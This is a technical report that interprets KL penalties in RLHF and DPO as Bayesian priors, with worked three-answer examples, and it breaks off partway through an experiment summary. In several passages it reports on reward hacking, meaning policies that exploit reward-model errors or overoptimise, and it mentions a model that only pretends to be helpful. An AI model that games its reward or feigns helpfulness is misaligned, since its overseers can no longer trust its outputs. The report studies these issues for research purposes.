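# Implicit priors and averaging over rewards in preference-based and KL-regularised fine-tuning

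## The training objectives, and where a prior can enter

In preference-based fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model toward answers that people prefer. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and fine-tuning shifts those probabilities. Most methods balance a reward, which is a number for how good an answer is, against a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a fixed earlier version.

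Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what one assumes before seeing the evidence, and uses the evidence to update it to a posterior. Several researchers interpret the KL penalty as a prior of this kind. If they are right, the penalty encodes assumptions as well as keeping training stable, and one can ask whether those assumptions are sensible. This interpretation is easy to get wrong because more than one thing in the training process can have a prior.

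### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) divides into three phases. In the first, developers further train a model that has already learned from a large body of text, using good example answers. A frozen copy of the result usually serves as the reference model, π_ref. Further training changes a second copy, the policy π, which gives answer y to prompt x with probability π(y|x).

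In the second phase, people compare answers. In *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator marks the first as better, and the two answers with that mark form a preference pair.

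Developers collect comparisons because people find it hard to give absolute scores consistently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports this difficulty from early experiments. Comparisons are also noisy. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

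A model of such data therefore has to be probabilistic. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one answer to another depend on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, so a reward difference of 0 gives a preference probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so preference data cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Lambert calls this model of preferences a useful approximation and not a law of nature.

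The reward comes from a second neural network, the reward model, which is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers adjust its weights (its numerical parameters) to make the observed preferences as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula.

In the third phase they train the policy to maximise

E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

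The first term is the average reward of answers that the policy generates. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log ratio of the policy's probability for each answer to the reference model's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. In this report a larger β means a stronger penalty, although some papers use the inverse.

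Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β·log(π/π_ref).

### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty is older than RLHF for language models. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016; conference version 2017), Jaques, Gu and colleagues first trained a network to continue melodies from data. They kept a fixed copy of it and used reinforcement learning to teach another network some rules of music theory, with a KL penalty for diverging from the fixed copy. Their objective, E[r]/c − KL, is maximised by the same policy as E[r] − c·KL, so their constant c plays the role of β. They took the approach from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while staying near a "prior policy", and they called the fixed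 copy by that name. The word "prior" thus entered this literature as a name for a distribution over actions, in this case the notes of a melody.

Ziegler and colleagues carried the penalty over to preference fine-tuning of a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. On tasks of continuing a text in a given style, 5,000 human comparisons were enough for people to prefer the fine-tuned model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. The researchers gave several reasons for the penalty:

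- It keeps the policy's answers varied.
- It stops the policy from wandering outside the range of texts on which the reward model is valid.
- In the style tasks it supplies part of the goal. People judged only style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Most RLHF implementations still use the penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But Lambert's *Lecture 10* reports that many developers leave it out when they train reasoning models and tool-using agents, whose results a program can often check.

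### A running example with three answers

All the calculations use one small example, in which a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives these answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so better answers are less likely. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers B to A with probability 0.73, and C to A with probability 0.88.

A further quantity is useful here. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

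H(π) = −E_π[log π(y|x)].

A policy that always gives the same answer has entropy 0. With three possible answers, entropy is highest when all are equally likely, at log 3, or about 1.10. (Logarithms are natural throughout.) The table compares three candidate policies, none of which is optimal at either value of β.

| Policy | P(A), P(B), P(C) | Average reward | Entropy | KL from reference | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
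| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as reference | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uniform | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Always C | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 1.77 |

A policy that always gives the best answer scores worse than one that has learned nothing when β = 1, but much better than both of the others when β = 0.1.

RLHF uses the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), in which the trained policy comes first. For the policy that always answers C, this is log(1/0.1), or 2.30. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is infinite for the same policy, because the policy gives zero probability to answers that the reference model does give.

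Expanding the logarithm shows how entropy and KL are related:

KL(π‖π_ref) = −H(π) − E_π[log π_ref(y|x)].

So a KL penalty has one term that favours a spread-out policy and another that favours answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. Because of the first term, Ziegler and colleagues could describe the penalty as an entropy bonus. If the reference model were uniform, the second term would be constant and only the entropy bonus would remain.

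### Bayes' rule and two kinds of point estimate

Let h be a hypothesis and D the data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of the hypothesis:

P(h|D) = P(D|h) · P(h) / P(D).

P(h) is the prior. P(D|h), the likelihood, is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(D) only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Computing a whole posterior often takes too much computation, so two common methods pick a single hypothesis instead. Maximum likelihood picks the h that maximises P(D|h), without using the prior. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate picks the h that maximises P(D|h)·P(h), which is the peak of the posterior. Neither method averages over the posterior or records how wide it is.

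Suppose that one rater has compared answers A and B once and preferred B. Let d be the unknown reward difference r(B) − r(A). The likelihood is σ(d), which keeps rising as d grows, so maximum likelihood has no finite solution. With a Gaussian prior on d with mean 0 and variance 1, the MAP estimate is 0.40. The full posterior has a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.91, only slightly below the prior's 1. It leaves about one chance in three that A is the better answer, which the MAP estimate alone does not show.

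Ordinary reward models discard the same information on a larger scale. *RewardUQ*, a 2026 paper on measuring the uncertainty of reward models, makes the point that they (*RewardUQ*, 2026) 

give a single number per answer and neglect the uncertainty that comes from training on a finite set of comparisons.

In MAP estimation, the log-prior acts as a penalty, because the estimate maximises log P(D|h) + log P(h). *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford course, gives the standard example, in which subtracting (λ/2) times the sum of squared rewards from the log-likelihood is equivalent to assuming a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ. The RLHF objective is also a score minus a penalty, but that alone does not make it a MAP objective, because its score is an average reward rather than the log-probability of observed data. A Bayesian reading needs a further argument, which must specify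 what the prior is over.

### Answers, reward functions and weights

One of the three candidates for the prior is a prior over answers, which is a distribution over outputs before the reward is taken into account. In the running example it is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as this prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective is then the posterior. The reward function is fixed in this account, with no uncertainty about it.

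A prior over reward functions is a distribution over possible ways of scoring the answers. In the running example a reward function is a list of three numbers. The list (0, 1, 2) is one possibility and (0, 1, −1) is another, and preference pairs make some lists more probable than others:

P(r|D) ∝ P(D|r) · P(r),

with the Bradley–Terry model as the likelihood. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies this rule to infer the objectives of language models, and treats a wide posterior as a sign that many different reward functions fit the same data.

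The third candidate is a prior over a network's weights. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for instance, treats the last-layer weights of a reward model as random. Laplace-LoRA fits an approximate posterior over a small set of added weights. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes how Bayesian reward models build on Laplace-LoRA.

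A prior over a reward model's weights determines a prior over its reward functions. Suppose the last layer computes r = w·h(y), where h(y) is the feature vector for answer y, and each weight in w has an independent Gaussian prior with variance s². The reward difference between two answers then has variance s²‖h(y₁) − h(y₂)‖², so the prior favours similar rewards for answers with similar features and allows larger differences between answers with very different features. A prior over reward functions does not determine a unique prior over weights, because many settings of the weights can compute the same reward function.

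Much of the confusion in this subject comes from mixing up priors over answers with priors over reward functions. Suppose raters have made so many comparisons that the reward differences in the running example are known exactly. The posterior over reward functions (up to a constant) then has no spread. Yet for any β above zero, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective still gives all three answers some probability, so the policy's spread cannot come from uncertainty about the reward.

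Even in careful work, it is easy to confuse a distribution over texts with beliefs about preferences. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes alignment as conditioning a pretrained model on "evidence about human preferences". Such evidence would ordinarily change beliefs about preferences, but here it changes a distribution over texts. Ziegler and colleagues also mix the two in their reasons for the KL penalty. One reason, coherence, concerns a property of answers, while the other, the reward model's limited range, is a reason to doubt the reward.

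Sources disagree more openly about whether DPO is maximum likelihood or maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. The Stanford course calls it maximum likelihood, and *MaPPO* (2025) takes the same view but proposes a MAP version that adds prior knowledge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) instead presents DPO itself as a MAP estimate, with a prior over whole policies proportional to exp(−β·KL). That prior is a distribution over distributions, so it differs from the reference model, which is a distribution over answers.

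With the levels separated, there are three questions to answer:

1. What do KL and entropy penalties assume when one reads them as priors over answers?
2. Does DPO approximate expected reward under a posterior over reward functions, or does it settle on a single reward function?
3. Is regularising the distribution over answers ever the same thing as being uncertain about the reward function?

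## How a KL penalty turns the reference model into a prior over answers

The RLHF objective has an exact solution in the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and an exponential of the reward as the likelihood. Whether fine-tuning is therefore a kind of Bayesian inference, or only shares its algebra, depends on what one accepts as evidence.

### The exact optimum

For a single prompt, the objective is a pair of sums over answers:

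J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The trick is to move the reward inside the logarithm. Since r(y) = β·log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β))].

The denominator gives every answer a weight, but these weights do not add up to one. Let Z be their sum, and divide by it to get a proper probability distribution:

Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

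This π* is the target distribution. Putting Z·π*(y) in place of the denominator, and taking log Z out of the sum, gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

Since Z does not depend on π, the objective reaches its maximum, β·log Z, only at π = π*. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same optimum with Lagrange multipliers and requires that β be positive, that the rewards have an upper bound, and that the reference model give some probability to every answer the policy can give. If the reference model gives an answer probability zero, that answer stays at zero however high its reward, just as a hypothesis with prior probability zero does under Bayes' rule.

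In the running example, the three answers have rewards 0, 1 and 2. Since exp(r/0.5) = exp(2r), the calculation for two values of β looks like this:

| Answer | π_ref | exp(r) | π_ref·exp(r) | π* at β = 1 | exp(2r) | π_ref·exp(2r) | π* at β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.27 |
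| C | 0.1 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 54.60 | 5.46 | 0.66 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.15 | 1 | | Z = 8.28 | 1 |

At β = 1, B is the most likely answer even though C has a higher reward, because the reference model gives B three times the probability of C, and C's extra unit of reward multiplies its weight by only 2.72. At β = 0.5, the same unit of reward multiplies C's weight by 7.39, so C becomes the most likely answer.

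The identity also explains the scores of the candidate policies in the previous section. The best possible score at β = 1 is log 2.15, or 0.77. The uniform policy scores 0.76, close to the best, because its KL divergence from π* is only 0.008. The policy that always answers C has a divergence of 1.07 from π*, so it scores 0.77 − 1.07 = −0.30.

One can compute π* by hand for three answers, but for a language model Z is a sum over every possible text, and there may be no setting of the network's weights that reproduces π* exactly. Statisticians often face this difficulty with posteriors, and one standard response is variational inference, in which they choose a family of distributions they can work with and search it for the member q with the smallest KL(q‖posterior). Maximising J is the same kind of search, over all the output distributions that the network can represent. Developers don't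 need to compute Z, because it shifts every policy's score by the same amount.

### Conditioning on an "optimal" event

So far only the algebra is Bayesian, because a reward is not the probability of any observed data. Korbak and colleagues close this gap with a construction from control as inference, a framework that treats choosing well as a problem of probabilistic inference. They introduce a binary variable O, where O = 1 means "optimal", and let its probability grow exponentially with the reward:

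P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β).

The probability P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β) cannot exceed 1, so every reward must be zero or negative. If rewards have an upper bound, we can subtract it from all of them, which changes Z but not π*. Bayes' rule then gives P(y | O = 1) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), which is π*.

In the running example, subtracting 2 turns the rewards into −2, −1 and 0. At β = 1, the probabilities of O = 1 are then 0.14 for A, 0.37 for B and 1 for C. If we draw answers from the reference model and keep each one with that probability, we keep about 29% of the draws, with A, B and C in the proportions 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. This procedure, rejection sampling, samples from the optimum of the RLHF objective without training anything.

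Korbak and colleagues give an example where the construction has a natural meaning. If r(y) is the log probability that a text y is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the variable O stands for "this text is inoffensive", and π* is the original model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

The same construction yields the training objective. The probability that a draw from the reference model is optimal is P(O = 1) = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). By Jensen's inequality, which bounds the logarithm of an average from below by the average of the logarithm, any policy π satisfies

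log P(O = 1) ≥ E_π[r(y)]/β − KL(π‖π_ref).

The right-hand side is the RLHF objective divided by β. Statisticians call this kind of bound the evidence lower bound, and the gap between its two sides is KL(π‖π*).

The construction can favour risky actions when a model acts in an environment that it does not control. Korbak points out that an agent which weighs actions by the exponential of total reward has an optimism bias, since it in effect assumes that the environment will always give it the best next state. Suppose an agent can take a safe action with reward 1, or a gamble that gives a reward of 10 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, and that the prior gives each action probability 0.5. The gamble's average reward is 0.1. If the agent makes a KL-regularised choice at β = 1, it uses average rewards and takes the gamble 29% of the time. If it conditions on O = 1, it averages exp(r) instead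 and takes the gamble 99% of the time, because lucky gambles make up almost all of the outcomes that count as optimal. When a model writes one answer and a fixed function scores it, each answer has a fixed reward, so the two calculations agree.

### Evidence that the designer supplies

Nobody observes O. The designer chooses to fine-tune as if every answer had turned out to be optimal, and chooses how strongly optimality depends on reward. Fan describes this more carefully, calling π* a Gibbs posterior, the result of a "generalized Bayes update". In generalised Bayesian inference, a statistician multiplies the prior by the exponential of a chosen score. This exponential is a pseudo-likelihood, meaning that it takes the likelihood's place in the formula but is not the probability of any data.

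The update rule itself is fully Bayesian. The odds between two answers after the update are the odds before it multiplied by a ratio that depends on the evidence alone:

π*(C)/π*(A) = [π_ref(C)/π_ref(A)] · exp((r(C) − r(A))/β).

Updating on one reward function and then another, in either order, gives the same result as updating once on their sum.

In the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(C) − r(A)) is the odds that a rater prefers C to A, which here are 7.39 to 1. The optimum multiplies the reference model's odds by the rater's odds raised to the power 1/β, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence 1/β times. The reference model's odds of C against A are 1 to 6, so at β = 1 the optimum's odds are 7.39 to 6, or about 1.23 to 1. At β = 0.5, squaring the rater's odds gives 54.6 to 1, and the optimum's odds are 9.1 to 1.

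The comparison with ordinary inference is weakest in how the size of the update is set. Ten coin tosses contribute ten likelihood factors, one for each observation. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 also multiplies ten identical factors together, but the developer has learned nothing new. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the size of the update also depends on the scale of the reward model.

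Evidence can also count more than once in a less obvious way when the reference model is an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning, which Lambert notes is possible. Suppose that developers train to the optimum at β = 1, make the result the new reference model, and train again with the same reward. Multiplying 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 by the same three exponentials and normalising gives 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. This is the optimum for β = 0.5 from the original model, so the rewards have counted twice even though β was 1 in both rounds.

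### Binary rewards and ordinary conditioning

The pseudo-likelihood comes closest to real evidence when the reward only marks answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose that the reward is 1 for acceptable answers and 0 for the rest, and that the reference model gives an acceptable answer with probability p. Under π* that probability becomes

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

In the running example, suppose B and C are acceptable, so p = 0.4. The optimum gives an acceptable answer 64% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1, and this share approaches 100% as β approaches zero. B remains three times as likely as C at every β, as in the reference model. The probabilities of A, B and C therefore approach 0, 0.75 and 0.25, the same distribution that ordinary conditioning of the reference model on "the answer is acceptable" gives.

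This result holds as β approaches zero, but not at β exactly zero, where every policy that gives only acceptable answers has the same average reward. Even a small penalty breaks this tie in favour of the policy that keeps B and C in their original ratio.

A designer can also get exact conditioning at any β by setting the reward to 0 for acceptable answers and to minus infinity for the others. Korbak and colleagues describe the equivalent target for a dialogue system that must never curse, which removes every text with a curse word and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

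Some alignment researchers value the Bayesian reading mainly for this link to conditioning. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat large language models as predictive models of the world, which people might use safely by conditioning them to predict desirable outputs. In *Interactions with other approaches*, a post based on that paper, they discuss the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", which holds that RLHF produces a model that implements some conditional of the pretrained distribution rather than, for instance, an agent. They argue that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice. They describe training without a penalty as an infinite update, which treats the observation as absolute truth.

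A reader of the post asked whether practice matches the theory. The reader's impression was that developers use much weaker penalties than Bayesian updating would require, which might be like updating on a pretend dataset with 50 copies of each example. The formula gives 50 copies for β = 0.02 if β = 1 counts each example once, which it does only if the reward is the logarithm of a probability.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people to estimate the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. At β = 1, the optimal policy π* is the reference model conditioned on the property, provided the estimates are accurate. At β = 0.5, the estimate is squared, as if two independent judges both had to find the property. When a log-probability is not available, Hubinger and colleagues recommend a bounded reward, which limits the size of the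 update.

We can know that a model implements some conditional without knowing which one. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a reward for helpfulness, which fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". The formula for π* doesn't distinguish these descriptions, because it depends only on texts and their rewards. The difference matters for how the model behaves on prompts that training did not cover.

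### The argument against plain reward maximisation

Korbak and colleagues use the identity to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without a penalty, the average reward is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the best text, or shares it among several that tie. They call this distribution collapse, and cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, story generation and other tasks. Reward hacking and poor exploration can make the collapse worse, but even a perfect reward function and perfect exploration would not prevent it, because the collapsed policy is the correct solution to the problem the developers posed.

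One can describe the penalised objective as reward maximisation too, with the modified reward

r(y) + β·log π_ref(y) − β·log π(y).

This reward depends on the policy being trained, so it changes during training. At the optimum, every answer has the same reward, β·log Z, which is 0.77 for A, B and C when β = 1. Korbak and colleagues object that the reinforcement learning view gives no reason to choose this odd reward, whereas it follows directly from the aim of matching π*.

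They also report what they call a double dissociation. Reinforcement learning without the KL penalty degenerates, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a forward KL divergence from a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gives results comparable to KL-regularised training. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward.

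The first half of this argument no longer holds in general. Lambert reports that some developers of reasoning models dropped the penalty to enhance learning. One possible defence, which Korbak made in the online discussion of the paper, is that early stopping and the clipping of large updates are implicit KL penalties and can still be seen as updating a prior. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the formal result covers such cases, although they suspect that the difference matters little in practice. Their doubt about the formal result is sound, because the derivation needs a fixed reference model and an explicit coefficient, and a limit on the size of each step supplies neither.

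The more durable contribution is the separation of modelling, which is choosing the target distribution, from inference, which is producing answers from it. Suppose a policy trained at β = 1 gives answer A 28% of the time, and its developers think that is too often. Better optimisation won't help, because the target distribution also gives A 28% of the time. They need a different reward, reference model or β. If the policy instead gives C 95% of the time, it is approximating the target poorly. The separation also makes training one inference method among several. Others leave the weights unchanged, such as discarding unacceptable samples and drawing again. Korbak and colleagues count both kinds as ways of approximating a posterior.

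They also list weaknesses of their account. It takes the reward model as given, although a reward model is only a proxy for what people want and a policy can exploit its errors. It offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also does not explain why, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022, average reward during RLHF training grows roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model.

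Part of that regularity does follow from π*. For small updates, the gain in average reward over the reference model is approximately

√(2 · Var · KL(π*‖π_ref)),

where Var is the variance of the reward under the reference model. The gain is first-order in 1/β and the divergence second-order, which is where the square root comes from. In the running example the variance is 0.45, and at β = 1 the divergence is 0.30, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.52 against a true gain of 0.56. But this compares exact optima for different values of β, while Bai and colleagues followed models in the course of training. Those models need not pass through the exact optima, so the formula makes the finding less surprising without fully explaining it.

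### The dispute over random answers

All of this assumes that a spread of answers is worth having, which commenters on the forum version of the paper disputed. One of them accepted the distinction between modelling and inference but held that developers should often aim for a policy with zero entropy. This commenter argued that the best action is not random and that a model should give the answer that looks best given its beliefs. Someone who wants several different attempts at a problem can reward the model for finding a solution given that the previous attempts failed. The commenter said that staying close to the original distribution "feels like more of a hack", a remark Korbak quotes in his reply, but still saw practical uses for the penalty, which keeps a policy exploring and slows its changes so that the reward model can keep up.

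Another commenter thought it very important to use RLHF in a way that corresponds to conditioning the original policy. People may never learn to give good feedback on tasks as hard as "actually say the truth", in which case staying close to existing data is an important protection against the model exploiting bad feedback. Staying close to the data is also desirable in principle if the goal is good predictions about the world.

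Korbak replied to the charge that the KL penalty is a hack by arguing that web text may have value of its own, because it contains human knowledge, rules of reasoning and values. If the distribution of web text is already roughly aligned with what people prefer, fine-tuning only has to adjust it, and the reward model only has to work on texts that resemble it. He added that, as a Bayesian, you "shouldn't trust your reward model blindly". When a commenter raised models that interact with search engines or people, he answered that the disagreement was mostly philosophical. Collapse onto the best action is arguably desirable for a decision-maker acting in the world, and closeness to the original distribution may then have only instrumental value. But closeness may be valuable in itself for a conversational system that stores knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

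Korbak and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They grant that for a translation or a summary one might care only about the single best output, but they give two reasons to keep the distribution. The distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and the single most probable output is often poor. Methods that use the whole distribution do better, for example by sampling many chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer. Both reasons support keeping a distribution to compute with more strongly than they support showing a user one random draw from it.

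Bayesian decision theory supports the objection when the reward is known and complete. A Bayesian uses a posterior to find the action with the highest expected value, then takes that action and has no need to draw one at random. In the running example, always answering C earns an average reward of 2, while the optimum at β = 1 earns 1.06. The difference is simply a loss unless the reference model's probabilities contain information about quality that the rewards omit.

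Korbak replies that they do carry such information, and in ordinary RLHF he is probably right. Ziegler and colleagues relied on this when they used the penalty to keep text coherent. But Korbak's remark about not trusting the reward model blindly is about reward functions rather than answers, and π* treats r as exact. It discounts a reward of 2 by the same amount whether the reward model was trained on thousands of similar answers or none.

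The reference model has usually already had supervised fine-tuning, so the prior reflects a developer's choice of example answers, whereas both sides of the exchange described it as web text. Fine-tuning makes the prior a better guide to good answers than raw web text would be, but also less like the neutral predictor of the world that the conditioning idea assumes.

### Extending the template to supervised fine-tuning and prompting

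Fan argues that the same Bayesian template covers most of the ways people adapt language models. In this template, one first constructs a target posterior from a reference model and some signal of quality, then fits a model to that posterior by minimising a forward KL divergence.

For RLHF, the target is π*, and the fitting step becomes weighted supervised fine-tuning. Developers sample answers from the reference model and train on each with weight exp(r/β). In the running example, A, B and C would get weights of 1, 2.72 and 7.39 at β = 1. The reference model produces them in proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the weighted data have the proportions of π*. A sufficiently flexible model trained on these data converges to π*.

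Fan's other main case is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from a few worked examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The theory assumes that tasks come from a prior distribution and that each task generates its own examples. The best possible predictor then computes a posterior over tasks from the examples and averages the tasks' predictions, weighted by that posterior. A large enough model, trained on enough tasks, should approximate this average in a single forward pass.

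In-context learning and KL-regularised training share a fitting step, but "posterior" means something different in each. In the theory of in-context learning, the examples are real data, each task gives them a definite probability, and the prediction averages over what is unknown. In KL-regularised training, the designer chooses the likelihood, and nothing unknown remains to average over. Fan likewise distinguishes true Bayes posteriors from designed Gibbs posteriors, and describes RLHF as supervised fine-tuning "on a designed information structure".

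Fan tested some consequences of the framework on Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. One experiment used cosine similarity to compare the directions in which different algorithms would change the smaller model's weights. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, had a similarity of 1.000 on all three random seeds when the sampled answers came from a distribution anchored to the reference model. Without the anchor, the similarity fell to between 0.11 and 0.36.

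That agreement is weak support for a Bayesian theory, since PPO and GRPO are similar algorithms that received the same rewards. Comparing GRPO with reward-weighted fine-tuning is more telling, because the theory connects them through a common target. Their similarity was only 0.1 to 0.2 with the anchor, and between −0.48 and 0.44 without it. Fan replies that the theory equates the targets and the form of the updates, not their directions. This reply is consistent, but it means the experiment could not have counted against the equivalence.

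Fan also examined what happens when sampled answers almost never earn a reward. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, Fan first let the model write out its thinking but cut it off at 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In 99.2% of the groups of answers to the same problem, every answer had the same reward, so there was nothing to learn from. With thinking switched off and a limit of 2,048 tokens, the share fell to 60.2%. Fan takes this as a case of poor overlap between the sampling distribution and the target. A simpler description also fits, which is that the model rarely gave an answer the checker could extract under the old settings (0.6% of outputs) and usually did under the new ones (84.6%).

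A final comparison trained 4-billion-parameter models with several methods on the same budget and tested them on 256 problems. The untrained model solved 83, and a version with some initial training on a larger model's output solved 91. The model solved 97 after GRPO, 100 after supervised fine-tuning on answers, and 106 after training with a reward-weighted method based on Fan's framework. The 95% interval for the gap between the reward-weighted method and the best standard one ran from −5.5 to +6.25 percentage points, so the experiment does not show which is more accurate. We would expect similar accuracy if the methods aim at similar targets, but methods with different targets can also solve similar numbers of problems. A direct test would compare a trained model's probability for each answer with that of π*, which none of these experiments did.

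## What the choice and strength of that prior do to the trained model

Developers who use a KL penalty choose a reference model and a coefficient β. Both appear in the target distribution, π* ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β), so we can work out before training how a given choice affects that target.

### An entropy bonus is a uniform prior

As the first section showed, −KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E_π[log π_ref(y|x)], and the last term is constant when the reference model is uniform. Adding an entropy bonus of β·H(π) to the reward therefore gives the same optimum as a KL penalty of strength β towards a uniform reference model, π*(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/β). A developer who replaces the reference model with an entropy bonus still has a prior, under which every possible answer is equally plausible.

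With the running example's rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the two priors lead to these targets:

| β | KL penalty: P(A), P(B), P(C) | Entropy bonus: P(A), P(B), P(C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.44, 0.36, 0.20 | 0.19, 0.31, 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.66 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |

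The entropy bonus looks better here, but only because the example's reference model prefers the worst answer.

Developers can also combine a KL penalty of strength β with an entropy bonus of strength η. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the optimum:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η)).

The exponent on π_ref is below 1, which flattens the prior, and the larger denominator reduces the reward's effect. With β = η = 1, the target probabilities in the running example are 0.305, 0.356 and 0.339, which is almost uniform.

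### Why a uniform prior is strange for text

Entropy bonuses are common in robot control. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) note in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that a uniform reference policy recovers the objective of Soft Actor–Critic, a popular algorithm in that field. A uniform prior over a motor's torque is easy to defend, since any torque within the limits is a possible movement.

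Most strings of tokens, however, are not possible answers to anything. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^249 strings of 53 tokens. Suppose, generously, that 10^50 of them are sensible summaries of some document. Nonsense then outnumbers sense by 10^199 to 1. For sensible summaries to make up half of the target distribution, their reward must exceed that of nonsense by β·log(10^199), or 458β. At β = 0.05 that is a gap of 23, which in the Bradley–Terry model means that a rater would choose the nonsense about once in ten billion comparisons. A fine-tuned reference model already puts most of its probability on readable text, so the reward gap doesn't need to be this large.

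A uniform prior also favours long answers. Strings of 53 tokens outnumber strings of 52 tokens by 50,000 to 1, so almost all of the prior's probability lies at the maximum length.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested such a prior on Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models summarised posts from the TL;DR dataset in at most 53 tokens. Çağatan and Akgün replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus divided by the answer's length, to stop the policy from increasing the bonus by writing longer answers. They tried six coefficients for the bonus between 0.01 and 0.5, and compared the results with ordinary RLHF at a KL coefficient of 0.05. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries against reference summaries.

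At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where the KL-penalised runs remained stable, training with the entropy bonus quickly led to overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score rises while the summaries get worse. Slower training helped only some of the models:

- The 1-billion model trained stably at 10⁻⁷ and improved on supervised fine-tuning, but it did about as well with the entropy coefficient set to zero.
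- The 2.8-billion model overoptimised with all six coefficients at both 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, and never beat supervised fine-tuning.
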